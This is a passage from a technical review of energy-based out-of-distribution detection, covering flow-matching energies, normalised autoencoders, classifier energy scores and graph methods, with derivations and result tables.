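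A lower bound does appear in their analysis, as an assumption. Suppose the slope of an explicit energy changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the step size η is at most 1/L. Each step of gradient descent then lowers the energy by at least (η/2)‖∇E‖². The total drop cannot exceed E(x₀) − E_min, where x₀ is the starting point and E_min the lowest possible energy. After K steps, the smallest squared slope so far is therefore at most

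2(E(x₀) − E_min)/(ηK).

Because the energy is known to be at least zero, one can calculate this limit from the starting energy alone. If that energy is 50 and η is 0.01, then within 10,000 steps the sampler must have passed a point where the squared slope is at most 1. Neither explicit variant provides such a floor by construction, and the guarantee no longer holds if the energy is unbounded below.

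Wang and Du report that Equilibrium Matching can detect OOD inputs without any additional module.

### Flow-matching energies for physical fields

Sun, Samaddar and Madireddy (2026), in *Composing Flow-Matching Energies with Known Physics*, model physical fields, which are grids of values that solve an equation from physics. They use flow matching, which mixes Gaussian noise x₀ and data x₁ as x = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁ and trains a network to predict the velocity x₁ − x₀. Rearranging the mixture shows that the velocity equals (x − x₀)/t. A network with velocity v therefore implies an average noise of x − tv, and by Tweedie's formula the slope of the log-density is

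∇ₓ log p_t(x) = −(x − tv)/(1 − t).

If the velocity is itself the slope of a function Φ(x, t), one can integrate this and obtain the energy

E(x, t) = (‖x‖² − 2tΦ(x, t)) / (2(1 − t)).

The training loss stays the standard one, with no negative samples. The cost is an extra differentiation in training and in sampling.

With standard layers, Φ grows at most linearly with the length of x, so at any t below 1 the quadratic term bounds the energy from below and makes the partition function finite. If Φ can be as large as b‖x‖, where b depends on the trained weights, the energy can fall to −t²b²/(2(1 − t)), or about −4,900 for b = 10 and t = 0.99. The formula breaks down at t = 1, so Sun and colleagues score inputs at a slightly earlier time.

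To test detection, they corrupt real fields in several ways and compare 256 real fields with 256 corrupted ones. They test the learned energy, the residual (how badly a field violates its equation) and a total that adds the squared residual to the energy. The squared residual is also a squared length, so it cannot be negative. On most corruptions, all three have an AUROC of 1 or nearly 1. The table shows four of the harder cases, from fields that solve the Poisson and Burgers equations.

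| Corrupted fields | Learned energy | Equation residual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, blurred | 0.636 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Burgers, blurred | 0.614 | 0.490 | 0.672 |
| Burgers, shifted in space | 1.00 | 0.558 | 1.00 |
| Burgers, weak noise | 1.00 | 0.843 | 1.00 |

A density detector should be expected to miss blurred fields. Sun and colleagues explain that these fields lie towards the peak of the density and outside the typical set, like the centre of a high-dimensional Gaussian. The equation residual detects blurring in the Poisson fields, because a blurred field no longer solves the equation. In the Burgers fields, the residual detects blurring no better than chance, and the total is only slightly better than the energy. All the corruptions are artificial, and adding noise to a smooth field makes it easy to recognise, so the many perfect results are weak evidence of how well subtler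 outliers would be detected.

### Why researchers chose these forms

The reasons given for these designs are stable training and the reuse of image networks, not the lower bound on the energy. Lee and colleagues first tried an ordinary design, a shared network with one output for the energy and another for the representation, but training was unstable. Learning the density pushed the shared features of all images towards one direction, while contrastive learning pushed them apart. Using the length of the feature vector for the density and its direction for the representation removed the conflict. They also proved that the squared norm loses no flexibility, which answers a possible objection to the design.

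Aarts and colleagues use the energy ½‖f(x)‖² because they can train it with the loss of an ordinary diffusion model. They mention that it is non-negative only to say that this does no harm. Zeng argues that a network that reduces an image to a single number may discard fine detail, whereas a denoising network has shortcuts that carry this detail from input to output.

Thornton and colleagues describe a further problem with energies built from diffusion models. Training differentiates the energy with respect to the image, then differentiates the result with respect to the weights. The first differentiation acts like extra layers without the normalisation and shortcuts that keep modern networks stable. Thornton and colleagues therefore look for an energy whose gradient with respect to the image resembles a network already known to work. Wang and Du have a similar aim, since both of their explicit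 energies reuse an existing network without new parameters.

A squared length is often a worse starting point for a pretrained network than a dot product, which has no built-in lower bound. The slope of ½‖f(x)‖² is Jᵀf(x), so the network's output never appears on its own. The slope of the residual energy does contain the ordinary denoiser, but the extra term can cancel most of it. The dot product is much better in the one-dimensional example. There, a residual energy built from the best denoiser starts with about 1% of the correct slope. The correct slope of the log-density is −0.990x, and its dot product with x has slope −1.98x. This is exactly twice the correct value, so halving the dot product fixes it.

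## Reconstruction error as an energy

Zeng's detector scores an image by how badly a network restores it. The best-known detector of this kind is the autoencoder. Its encoder compresses an input x into a short code z, and its decoder rebuilds x from z. Training minimises the reconstruction error, usually the squared distance between an input and its rebuilt version. The detector flags any input with a large error, on the assumption that the network rebuilds familiar inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly. The error is never negative, so as an energy it is bounded below by zero, but an ordinary autoencoder has no partition function and defines no density.

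### Why autoencoders rebuild outliers

The training loss contains only the errors of the training inputs, so nothing in it raises the error elsewhere, and an outlier's error depends on how the network happens to extrapolate. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025), by the CMS Collaboration at the particle physics laboratory CERN, traces the failure to this missing constraint.

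Bouman and Heskes (2025) show in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* that a linear autoencoder can reconstruct inputs far from the data with zero error. When trained to its optimum with a code of d numbers, it projects every input onto the plane spanned by the d directions in which the data vary most. A point already on that plane comes back unchanged, however far it lies from the data. The same can happen in a network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and are linear for positive ones. If the data lie on the diagonal between (0, 0) and (1, 1), a small ReLU autoencoder that reconstructs them perfectly can also reconstruct (1000, 1000) perfectly.

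Yoon, Noh and Park (2021), in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, show that autoencoders can also reconstruct outliers near the data well. When the data form two clusters, the decoder's outputs vary smoothly from one to the other, and the network reconstructs inputs between them with little error. Autoencoders also seem to reconstruct images part by part. An autoencoder trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) could reconstruct digits with one half blacked out, as well as images that joined the top of one digit to the bottom of another. The AUROCs for detecting these two kinds of image were only 0.523 and 0.761, respectively.

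Shortening the code improves detection only within a narrow range. When Yoon, Noh and Park trained autoencoders on every digit except 9, the AUROC for detecting nines was 0.825 with a code of 8 numbers, 0.626 with 2 and 0.506 with 64. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026) still describes the conditions for reliable autoencoder detection as insufficiently understood.

### Adding a partition function

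The normalised autoencoder of Yoon, Noh and Park treats the reconstruction error l(x) as an energy:

p(x) = exp(−l(x)/T) / Z.

Multiplying the negative log-likelihood by T gives the training loss

(average error on the data) + T log Z.

The first term is the ordinary autoencoder loss. The second grows with the volume of inputs that the network reconstructs well, whether or not they resemble the data, so it penalises the network for reconstructing outliers.

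The linear case shows how the two terms balance. Suppose the encoder multiplies the input by a matrix W and the decoder multiplies the code by Wᵀ. The error is xᵀ(I − WᵀW)²x, so the density is a Gaussian with mean zero and

Σ⁻¹ = 2(I − WᵀW)²/T,

where Σ is the covariance matrix. Take two inputs, a code of one number, W = (w, 0) and T = 2. The network rebuilds (x₁, x₂) as (w²x₁, 0), with error

(1 − w²)²x₁² + x₂².

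At w² = 0.9, the diagonal entries of Σ⁻¹ are 0.01 and 1, so the variances are 100 and 1. The network reconstructs (20, 0) as (18, 0) and (0, 2) as (0, 0). Both inputs have a squared error of 4 and lie two standard deviations from the mean.

At w = 1 the error is x₂². It is never negative, but it is zero along the whole line x₂ = 0, so the integral of exp(−x₂²/2) over the plane is infinite and the energy does not define a probability density. This case is the perfectly trained linear autoencoder of Bouman and Heskes, which exactly reconstructs points at any distance along the line.

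Suppose the data have variance 100 in the first input and 1 in the second. The normalizing constant Z is 2π/(1 − w²) when w² is below 1.

| w² | Average error | 2 log Z | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26 | 5.06 | 31.06 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 8.28 | 10.28 |
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 12.89 | 13.90 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite | infinite |

Training an ordinary autoencoder would give w = 1, which has the smallest error. Training the normalised one gives w² = 0.9, where the model's variances match the data's. It then reconstructs only 90% of the first input, so its error grows with distance along the line.

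With a one-dimensional code, the second variance is fixed at T/2. Yoon, Noh and Park show that maximum likelihood reproduces the full covariance of the data if the code has at least as many dimensions as the input. An ordinary linear autoencoder with a code that large would copy every input.

For images, where Z is always finite, a network that copies every input gives the uniform distribution. Normalisation therefore only discourages copying, rather than ruling it out as it does on an unbounded plane.

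### Training step by step

Yoon, Noh and Park first train an ordinary autoencoder for 100 passes through the data (epochs) on MNIST and 120 on CIFAR-10. In shorter runs with the digit 9 held out, normalised training reached an AUROC of 0.945 after 50 epochs of this pre-training, but only 0.552 without it. The pre-trained autoencoder alone scored 0.539.

Each later update needs negative samples, which are inputs that the current network reconstructs well. Such an input must lie close to its reconstruction, which is an output of the decoder, so Yoon, Noh and Park start the search among the decoder's outputs. They call this on-manifold initialisation. A first Markov chain, the latent chain, moves through the space of codes. As in Du and Mordatch's scheme, it usually starts from a replay buffer, which here holds 10,000 earlier codes. The energy of a code z is the autoencoder's reconstruction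 error on the decoder's output for z. The chain takes 10 Langevin steps for MNIST and 20 for CIFAR-10. After each step, the sampler rescales the code to length 1 to keep it on the sphere where all codes lie.

The decoder then turns the final code into an image, and a second chain starts from that image in pixel space, with 50 steps for MNIST and 40 for CIFAR-10. The noise shrinks as the chain proceeds, and the chain's end point is the negative sample.

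The update lowers the average reconstruction error on a batch of training images and raises it on the negative samples. If the network reconstructs some kind of outlier well, that outlier has low energy, so the chains should eventually reach it. The update then makes its reconstruction worse. This phase lasts 50 epochs at a low learning rate.

The last term in the loss penalises the average squared energy of the negative samples, which keeps their errors from growing without limit. Du and Mordatch penalise the data's energies as well. The normalised autoencoder doesn't need this, because the data's errors can't fall below zero. If every data point had error u and every negative sample had error v, and both could vary freely, the loss would be u − v + v², which is smallest at u = 0 and v = 0.5.

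Once training is over, scoring an input takes a single pass through the autoencoder, with no sampling.

Because of the energy's scale, the nominal density poorly describes how the chains behave. Yoon, Noh and Park divide the squared error by the number of pixel values. In the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, both the pixels and the decoder's outputs lie between 0 and 1, so the energy does too. At T = 1, no image can then have more than e (about 2.7) times the density of another, so the distribution is almost uniform. But the CIFAR-10 sampler behaves as if the energy were 50,000 times larger at the start of the chain. Du and Mordatch's sampler also behaves as if its energy were much larger.

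The starting points of the chains also affect detection. In the short runs with the digit 9 held out, dropping both the latent chain and the buffer gave an AUROC of 0.839. A latent chain of 10 steps without the buffer gave 0.936, and adding the buffer raised this to 0.957. When the codes were not restricted to a sphere, the full procedure reached only 0.662. Yoon, Noh and Park note that the effect of the spherical codes is not yet well understood.

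### Detection of held-out digits and other datasets

In the main MNIST test, Yoon, Noh and Park hold out one digit, train on the other nine and use the held-out digit as the OOD class. They repeat this for all ten digits. The table gives AUROCs for four difficult digits and the average over all ten.

| Model | 1 | 4 | 7 | 9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised autoencoder | 0.919 | 0.949 | 0.975 | 0.934 | 0.955 |
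| Same, trained with contrastive divergence | 0.098 | 0.656 | 0.537 | 0.500 | 0.679 |
| Same, trained with persistent chains | 0.114 | 0.690 | 0.509 | 0.544 | 0.682 |
| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.131 | 0.661 | 0.542 | 0.537 | 0.677 |
| Variational autoencoder, error as score | 0.391 | 0.860 | 0.774 | 0.721 | 0.839 |
| Du and Mordatch's EBM | 0.401 | 0.664 | 0.572 | 0.522 | 0.672 |

The first four rows use the same network architecture and the same non-negative error, and differ only in training. With contrastive divergence or persistent chains, normalised training does almost no better than an ordinary autoencoder. The large improvement comes from the negative samples obtained with on-manifold initialisation. A toy example with eight clusters suggests why. The short chains of contrastive divergence never reached a false region of high density between the clusters, so training did not remove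 it.

The next table gives AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the training data.

| OOD images | Normalised autoencoder | Ordinary autoencoder | Du and Mordatch's EBM | Glow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant grey | 0.963 | 0.006 | 0.192 | 0.384 |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 0.819 | 0.650 | 0.216 | 0.222 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.920 | 0.175 | 0.371 | 0.260 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.887 | 0.655 | 0.477 | 0.419 |
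| Noise | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The ordinary autoencoder makes the same mistake as the density models that assign higher density to house numbers than to photographs, and the lower bound on its energy does not prevent this. Yoon, Noh and Park argue that the normalised autoencoder avoids the mistake because simple images tend to lie among the decoder's outputs, so the sampling chains reach them and training raises their reconstruction error.

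The comparison with the unbounded EBM is weak evidence about the effect of the bound, because the models differ in other ways. Du and Mordatch's network maps the image to one number instead of reconstructing it, has no pre-training, and starts its sampling chains in pixel space. It also uses spectral normalization and a different penalty. Its score is uncertain too, because Du and Mordatch reported 0.63 for SVHN, against 0.371 in this comparison. With the higher score, the normalised autoencoder's lead would be 0.29 instead of 0.55.

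The method's performance still depends on the length of the code. With the digit 9 held out, it beat the best ordinary autoencoder for codes of 16 to 128 numbers, peaking at 0.926 with 32. For codes of 2, 4 or 8 numbers, it did worse than an ordinary autoencoder of the same size. Yoon, Noh and Park chose settings such as the code length using a separate set of outliers (constant grey images for the MNIST tests and padded digits for CIFAR-10), so the detector had some help from OOD data.

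Its generated images are much weaker. On 64×64-pixel images of faces, its FID was 94.0, compared with 127.9 for an ordinary autoencoder, 48.1 for a variational autoencoder and 10.2 for a model trained by score matching.

The CMS paper also reports that normalised autoencoders train unstably and can still reconstruct outliers. Their loss is the average error on the training data minus the average error on negative samples, so the network can keep lowering it by raising the second error. CMS replaces this loss with the Wasserstein distance between the training data and the negative samples, which is the smallest average distance one must move points to turn one distribution into the other. The energy remains the reconstruction error. CMS trained the network only on simulated jets (sprays of particles from collisions) from known physics, then tested whether it could detect simulated jets that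 partly consist of invisible dark matter. CMS reports stable training and strong detection for a wide range of such signals, where an ordinary autoencoder failed.

### Negative samples near the data

Manifold projection-diffusion recovery (Yoon et al., 2023) uses one autoencoder to guide the sampler and a separate network to compute the energy. The autoencoder is an ordinary one, and its weights stay fixed. The method encodes each training image x, adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the code and decodes the result. This changes the image's colours or shapes, whereas adding noise to the pixels would only make it grainy.

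The energy network then learns to recover the original image from the noisy code z̃. If f is the encoder, Bayes' rule gives

p(x | z̃) ∝ exp(−E(x) − ‖z̃ − f(x)‖²/(2σ²)).

The second term keeps the negative samples near the training image. It does not depend on the energy network's weights, so the update has the usual form. Yoon and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this procedure finds the correct density whichever autoencoder it uses.

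In practice they multiply the second term by 0.0001 in the latent chain and drop it from the pixel chain for images, because its gradient added noise-like patterns and made training unstable. Image samples stay near the data mainly because the chains start there and are short, with 10 steps on the code and 20 on the pixels for CIFAR-10.

Yoon and colleagues used nearly the same procedure to train both of their energies, an unbounded single number and the reconstruction error of a second autoencoder.

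The MNIST results in the table are areas under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). Random scores would give an AUPR of about 0.1, since roughly a tenth of the test digits are OOD. The other results are AUROCs. For CIFAR-100, both energies take features from a large pretrained image network as input.

| Training data | OOD data | Single number | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST without one digit | Digit 1 | 0.764 | 0.844 |
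| | Digit 4 | 0.823 | 0.711 |
| | Digit 5 | 0.741 | 0.757 |
| | Digit 7 | 0.857 | 0.850 |
| | Digit 9 | 0.478 | 0.569 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.986 | 0.981 |
| | Textures | 0.658 | 0.798 |
| | Single colour | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| | CIFAR-100 | 0.558 | 0.635 |
| | CelebA faces | 0.731 | 0.828 |
| CIFAR-100 features | CIFAR-10 | 0.834 | 0.863 |
| | SVHN | 0.991 | 0.993 |
| | CelebA faces | 0.918 | 0.866 |

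The reconstruction error does better in eight rows and the unbounded single-number energy in four. On SVHN, where ordinary density models fail most clearly, the unbounded energy does as well as the reconstruction error. The reconstruction error has its largest leads on textures, faces and CIFAR-100 images.

Yoon and colleagues attribute the advantage to the autoencoder's tendency to give high energy to inputs away from the surface on which the data lie, which is why the reconstruction energy matched the true density more closely in a two-dimensional test with eight clusters. The tendency comes from compressing and rebuilding the input. A single-output network followed by a softplus would also have an energy bounded below by zero, but it would lack this tendency.

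The two energies are also trained differently. On images, the autoencoder starts from pre-trained weights and the single-output network starts from scratch. The penalty applies to the energies of both data and negative samples for the single-output network, but only to those of negative samples for the autoencoder. For MNIST, the single-output network also has spectral normalization, a higher learning rate and a shorter latent chain.

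The choice of guiding autoencoder can matter more than the form of the energy. On CIFAR-10, with the reconstruction energy and one guide at a time, the AUROC on SVHN was 0.827 for a guide with a 32-dimensional code, 0.933 for 64 dimensions and 0.989 for 128. This range of 0.16 is wider than any gap between the two energies in the table. Yoon and colleagues therefore combine all three guides in the CIFAR-10 results above.

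The training procedure also matters. With the same autoencoder architecture for the energy, the 2021 method scored below the newer method on SVHN (0.935), textures (0.747) and CIFAR-100 (0.632), but above it on faces (0.874). Yoon and colleagues also tested the reconstruction energy on 47 tabular datasets, where its average rank among 14 detectors was 4.43, against 5.28 for the next best, isolation forest. Its improvement over an ordinary autoencoder was largest on the datasets where that autoencoder detected poorly.

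### Checking the density in particle physics

Das, Ostertag-Henning and colleagues (2026), in *NAE, Statistically*, ask whether the energy of a normalised autoencoder tracks the density of the data, and how certain it is. They first train one on 500,000 points from a mixture of two Gaussians in the plane, with the temperature T as an extra parameter. The code has three numbers, one more than the input, so an ordinary autoencoder could copy its inputs. The normalised autoencoder learned the density well. Its log-density had a correlation of 0.979 with the true one over a grid of points, and was within 10% of it at most test points. A classifier could hardly distinguish its samples from real ones (AUROC 0.536). The lower bound on the energy did not prevent a good fit, as expected, because the true density is bounded from above.

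To measure uncertainty, Das and colleagues replace each weight in the decoder's last layer with a Gaussian distribution. Drawing many sets of weights gives a range of energies for each input. On the toy data these ranges were slightly too narrow, especially far from the two peaks.

They then apply both versions to 40-by-40-pixel images of simulated jets. Jets from top quarks typically have three prongs, while ordinary jets, called QCD jets, have one. Das and colleagues train on 100,000 jets of one kind and treat the other kind as OOD. The table gives AUROCs, with one standard deviation for the versions with uncertain weights.

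| Model | Trained on QCD jets, detects top jets | Trained on top jets, detects QCD jets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.895 | 0.391 |
| Normalised autoencoder | 0.904 | 0.807 |
| Ordinary, uncertain weights | 0.896 ± 0.001 | 0.432 ± 0.037 |
| Normalised, uncertain weights | 0.913 ± 0.002 | 0.729 ± 0.054 |

The ordinary autoencoder fails in the second column because it reconstructs the simpler QCD jets well. Normalised training mostly fixes this. In the first column, it raises the AUROC slightly but gives worse results at strict thresholds. At the threshold that catches 20% of top jets, the ordinary autoencoder wrongly flags one QCD jet in 107, and the normalised one flags one in 75. A classifier trained on labelled jets of both kinds reaches an AUROC of 0.973.

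The true density of jets is unknown, so Das and colleagues test it indirectly. If one model fits top jets and another fits QCD jets, then

log p_top(x) − log p_QCD(x) = (E_QCD(x) − E_top(x))/T + constant.

A well-calibrated classifier estimates the left side independently. The correlation between the two sides was 0.851 for the normalised autoencoder and 0.878 for the version with uncertain weights, though some of this correlation probably comes from the large differences between the two kinds of jet. When training also set the temperature T, the energy differences often had the wrong scale, so Das and colleagues fixed T at a value that made the slope close to 1. The scales therefore agree because T was tuned, and the tuning needs examples of the signal. They say they don't yet have a good way to learn T for inputs with so many dimensions.

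Das and colleagues chose their settings to fit the density, but an earlier normalised autoencoder with a shorter code detected QCD jets better. When they trained a model with that shorter code, its generated jets matched real ones much less closely. A classifier can easily tell even their own model's jets from real ones, although several physical properties, such as the mass, have similar distributions in both.

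### An autoencoder beside an unbounded energy

*Learning Through Energy Refinement and Manifold Projection* (Zemouri, 2026) also combines an autoencoder with an energy-based model, but the energy is the unrestricted output of a separate network. The autoencoder only improves the samples. Each sampling cycle runs 10 Langevin steps on the energy, adds noise, passes the image through the autoencoder and runs 10 more Langevin steps. The autoencoder learns from the images in the replay buffer, with a loss that adds the energy of its output to its reconstruction error. An outlier that the autoencoder reconstructs well can still have a high energy, because the detection score does not depend on the reconstruction.

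Zemouri tested the model on MNIST only. Across nine runs, the best AUROCs ranged from 96.5% to 98.4%, and the lowest replay-buffer energies ranged from −3.2 to −5.0. Detection was therefore strong even though the energy had no floor at zero. Zemouri links strongly negative energies to good detection, but the nine runs give little support for this, because all of them had strongly negative energies and the run with the lowest, −5.02, had the second-lowest AUROC. Zemouri also does not name the OOD images, so one cannot compare these scores with the MNIST results of the other models.

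The checkpoints that best detected out-of-distribution inputs often did not generate the best digits. Choosing the checkpoint with the largest energy gap between training images and buffer samples gave less varied digits and FIDs between 8,790 and 20,593, while choosing by the FID of generated images gave FIDs between 2,834 and 4,589. Zemouri computes these distances with a classifier trained on MNIST, so they are not comparable with the FIDs in other papers.

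## Energy scores taken from classifiers

Normalised autoencoders and the other models described so far learn their energies from unlabelled data, usually with the help of negative samples. Liu and colleagues instead compute an energy from an ordinary image classifier, without retraining it. This energy is not bounded from below, and the classifier's training does not make it correspond to a probability density.

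### From class outputs to an energy

A classifier with K classes turns an input x into K numbers, f₁(x) to f_K(x), known as its outputs or logits. The softmax function converts them into class probabilities:

p(k | x) = exp(f_k(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x)).

Let −f_k(x) be the energy of the input x together with the label k. The unnormalised density of this pair is exp(f_k(x)), and summing over the labels gives an unnormalised density for x alone. Its negative logarithm is an energy. With a temperature T, this is

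E(x) = −T · log Σ_k exp(f_k(x)/T).

At T = 1 the sum is the denominator of the softmax function, so the score takes almost no extra computation. The sum is at least its largest term and at most K times that term, so the energy lies between −f_max(x) − log K and −f_max(x), where f_max(x) is the largest output. For ten classes these limits are only 2.3 apart. The energy is therefore roughly the negative of the largest output, and it has a lower bound only if that output has an upper bound.

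The usual alternative is the classifier's confidence, the highest of its class probabilities. At T = 1,

log(confidence) = f_max(x) + E(x).

Confidence depends only on the differences between outputs, while energy also depends on their overall level, as two inputs to a three-class classifier show.

| Outputs | Confidence | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 3, 1 | 0.992 | −8.01 |
| 5, 0, −2 | 0.992 | −5.01 |

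A detector based on confidence cannot separate these inputs, but an energy threshold of −6 flags the second as out-of-distribution. Liu and colleagues report a real example. Their classifier gave a CIFAR-10 photograph a confidence of 1.0 and an image of a house number 0.99, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11, respectively.

"Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" (Liu et al., 2020) tested the energy score on a network trained on CIFAR-10, with six sets of OOD images (textures, house numbers, places and three sets of scenes). Replacing softmax confidence with the energy score lowered the average FPR95 from 51.04% to 33.01%, but raised the average AUROC only from 90.90% to 91.88%. Most of the improvement is therefore at thresholds that accept nearly all in-distribution inputs. The gain was largest on one set of resized scenes, where FPR95 fell from 52.15% to 27.58%.

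### Whether the score follows the density

Liu and colleagues conclude that their scores are "provably aligned with the density of inputs". The classification loss doesn't support this. It is the average of −log p(y | x) over the training examples, where y is the correct label. If we add the same number g(x) to all outputs for an input x, exp(g(x)) multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the softmax function and cancels. The loss stays the same, but the energy becomes

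−T · log Σ_k exp((f_k(x) + g(x))/T) = E(x) − g(x).

Since g can be any function, a classifier can be given any energy function without changing its predictions. For example, one could choose g so that images of house numbers get the lowest energy. In the table above, the outputs in the second row are those in the first minus 3.

Grathwohl et al. (2019) had already pointed out in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* that shifting all of a classifier's outputs for an input by the same amount does not change its predictions but does change the density computed from the outputs. Burapacheep and Li (2024) write in *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector* that existing scores for classifiers either cannot be rigorously interpreted as log-likelihoods or need strong assumptions about the density.

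Liu and colleagues' argument for the alignment is that training lowers the energy of the training data. Suppose each output is a free parameter. A small gradient step raises the correct output in proportion to 1 − p(y | x) and lowers every other output k in proportion to p(k | x). The energy then changes in proportion to

Σ_{k≠y} p(k | x)² − p(y | x) · (1 − p(y | x)).

With two classes and a correct-class probability of 0.9, this is 0.01 − 0.09 = −0.08, so the energy falls. With a correct-class probability of 0.2, it is 0.64 − 0.16 = +0.48, so the energy rises. Training lowers the energy of every example whose correct class has more than half the probability, but it can raise the energy of misclassified examples. It does not directly affect the energy of inputs from outside the training distribution.

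In this example the increases and decreases in the outputs cancel, so their sum never changes. If two outputs add up to zero, they are a and −a, and the energy −log(exp(a) + exp(−a)) depends only on the absolute value of a. The energy then ranks inputs in the same order as confidence does. Any further information in the energy of a real two-class network must come from how shared weights set the overall level of the outputs. Liu and colleagues observe that the largest output tends to be higher for familiar inputs, which is useful for detection but does not follow from the loss.

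The effect of temperature suggests that the average output alone is a weak signal. For large T, the energy is approximately −T log K minus the average output, so it ranks inputs by that average and ignores differences between the outputs. Liu and colleagues found that FPR95 got worse as they raised T from 1 to 1,000, and they recommend T = 1.

*TriScore* (2026) notes that some classes also get systematically larger outputs, even when the input gives no stronger evidence for them. It therefore subtracts each class's average output on familiar data before computing the energy.

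### The joint energy-based model

Grathwohl and colleagues train the density that the outputs define. Their joint energy-based model (JEM) gives an image x with label y the density exp(f_y(x))/Z, so the energy of the image alone is the formula above with T = 1. The log-likelihood splits into two parts:

log p(x, y) = log p(x) + log p(y | x).

The second part is the ordinary classification objective. The first contains −E(x) − log Z, so training on it lowers the energy of the training images and raises the energy of negative samples. Adding g(x) to the outputs now changes the likelihood, so g(x) is no longer arbitrary, as it is in ordinary training.

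The negative samples come from 20 Langevin steps per update, with a replay buffer like Du and Mordatch's. Because these short chains are biased, Grathwohl and colleagues keep the classification term separate so that its gradient stays exact. When they instead trained a density for each class, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92.9% to 30.1%. An ordinary classifier of similar design reached 95.8%. Training regularly diverged, and they had to restart it with a lower learning rate or stronger regularisation.

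The table gives AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. Liu and colleagues measured the last row on their own classifier.

| Model | Score | SVHN | Blends of CIFAR-10 images | CIFAR-100 | CelebA faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEM | Density | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| JEM | Confidence | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| JEM | Slope of the log-density | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Ordinary classifier | Confidence | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
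| Ordinary classifier | Energy | 0.91 | – | 0.87 | 0.78 |

JEM's density detects OOD images less well than its own confidence does on all four sets. It also does worse than the energy of an ordinary classifier that wasn't trained to represent a density. A NeurIPS reviewer asked Liu and colleagues to explain this, since the two scores use the same formula up to a constant. The networks differ in training and in other details, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the energy score works because it follows the density. Training on pixel densities may even harm the score, because such densities often favour simple images.

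The slope score flags images where the log-density changes quickly. Grathwohl and colleagues argue that a dense point outside the typical set should have a steep slope, because the density around it must be low. The standard Gaussian is a counterexample. Its log-density has slope zero at the centre and a slope of about 55 at a typical sample in 3,072 dimensions, so the centre would count as the most familiar point under this score. The score improves on JEM's density in the table, but this argument can't explain the improvement in general.

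### Fine-tuning towards two margins

Liu and colleagues also fine-tune the classifier with a set of known outliers. They add to the classification loss

λ · [average of max(0, E(x_in) − m_in)² + average of max(0, m_out − E(x_out))²],

where x_in is a familiar image, x_out is an outlier, and λ is 0.1. For CIFAR-10 the best margins were m_in = −23 and m_out = −5. A familiar image with energy −20 then has a penalty of 3² = 9, and so does an outlier with energy −8. The outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of web images from which they removed all CIFAR images. Fine-tuning took about six minutes on one graphics card.

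The margins in "energy-bounded learning" set targets for the scores but no lower bound, despite the name. For example, a familiar image with a score of −40 and an outlier with a score of +30 both have zero penalty.

The margin loss does settle the level that the classification loss leaves open. Consider an input x with density p_in(x) among the familiar images and p_out(x) among the outliers, both positive. Setting the derivative of the expected penalty to zero gives

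E(x) = (p_in(x) · m_in + p_out(x) · m_out) / (p_in(x) + p_out(x)).

With margins of −23 and −5, an input equally common in both sets should have energy −14, and one three times as common among the outliers should have energy −9.5. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the energy therefore increases with the ratio p_out/p_in, which is the best possible score for detecting those outliers but isn't guaranteed to work for other kinds. The classification loss doesn't conflict with this solution, because adding the same g(x) to every logit can move the energies to their targets without changing the predictions.

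Liu and colleagues compared the result with outlier exposure, an earlier method that fine-tunes the classifier to spread its class probabilities evenly on the outliers. Both methods used the same outliers and training settings. The table gives percentages averaged over the six test sets. The distance score measures how far an image's features lie from the clusters of the known classes.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-100, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, AUROC |
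|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 51.04 | 90.90 | 80.41 | 75.53 |
| Energy | 33.01 | 91.88 | 73.60 | 79.56 |
| Distance to class clusters | 37.08 | 93.27 | 54.04 | 84.12 |
| Outlier exposure | 8.53 | 98.30 | 58.10 | 85.19 |
| Energy after fine-tuning | 3.32 | 98.92 | 47.55 | 88.46 |

Fine-tuning with margins lowered FPR95 on CIFAR-100 by 10.55 points compared with outlier exposure. Classification error barely changed, from 5.16% to 4.87% on CIFAR-10 and from 24.04% to 24.58% on CIFAR-100. The benefit on CIFAR-100 varied widely between out-of-distribution test sets. FPR95 fell from 85.82% to 28.97% on house numbers, but only from 81.04% to 67.23% on iSUN scenes, where the distance score reached 26.10% without training on outliers. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned each model only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs.

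They also tried a single margin on the difference between the two energies. The difference stabilized but the energies did not, similar to Du and Mordatch's model, where the energies drifted while the difference between them stayed steady.

### Extreme scores on graphs

Some classifiers label the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Energy-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Graph Neural Networks*, compute each node's energy, then repeatedly replace it with a weighted average of that energy and the mean energy of the node's neighbours. This helps because linked nodes tend to come from the same distribution.

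Averaging also spreads extreme energies to neighbouring nodes. Suppose a familiar node has energy −6 and its three neighbours have energies −6, −6 and 18. The neighbours' mean is 2, so with equal weights the node's energy rises to −2, and a threshold of −4 would wrongly flag it as OOD. Likewise, a familiar node with a very low energy can pull an OOD neighbour below the threshold. *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) attributes the extreme values to the lack of bounds on the energy and to the shifts g(x) that the classification loss ignores.

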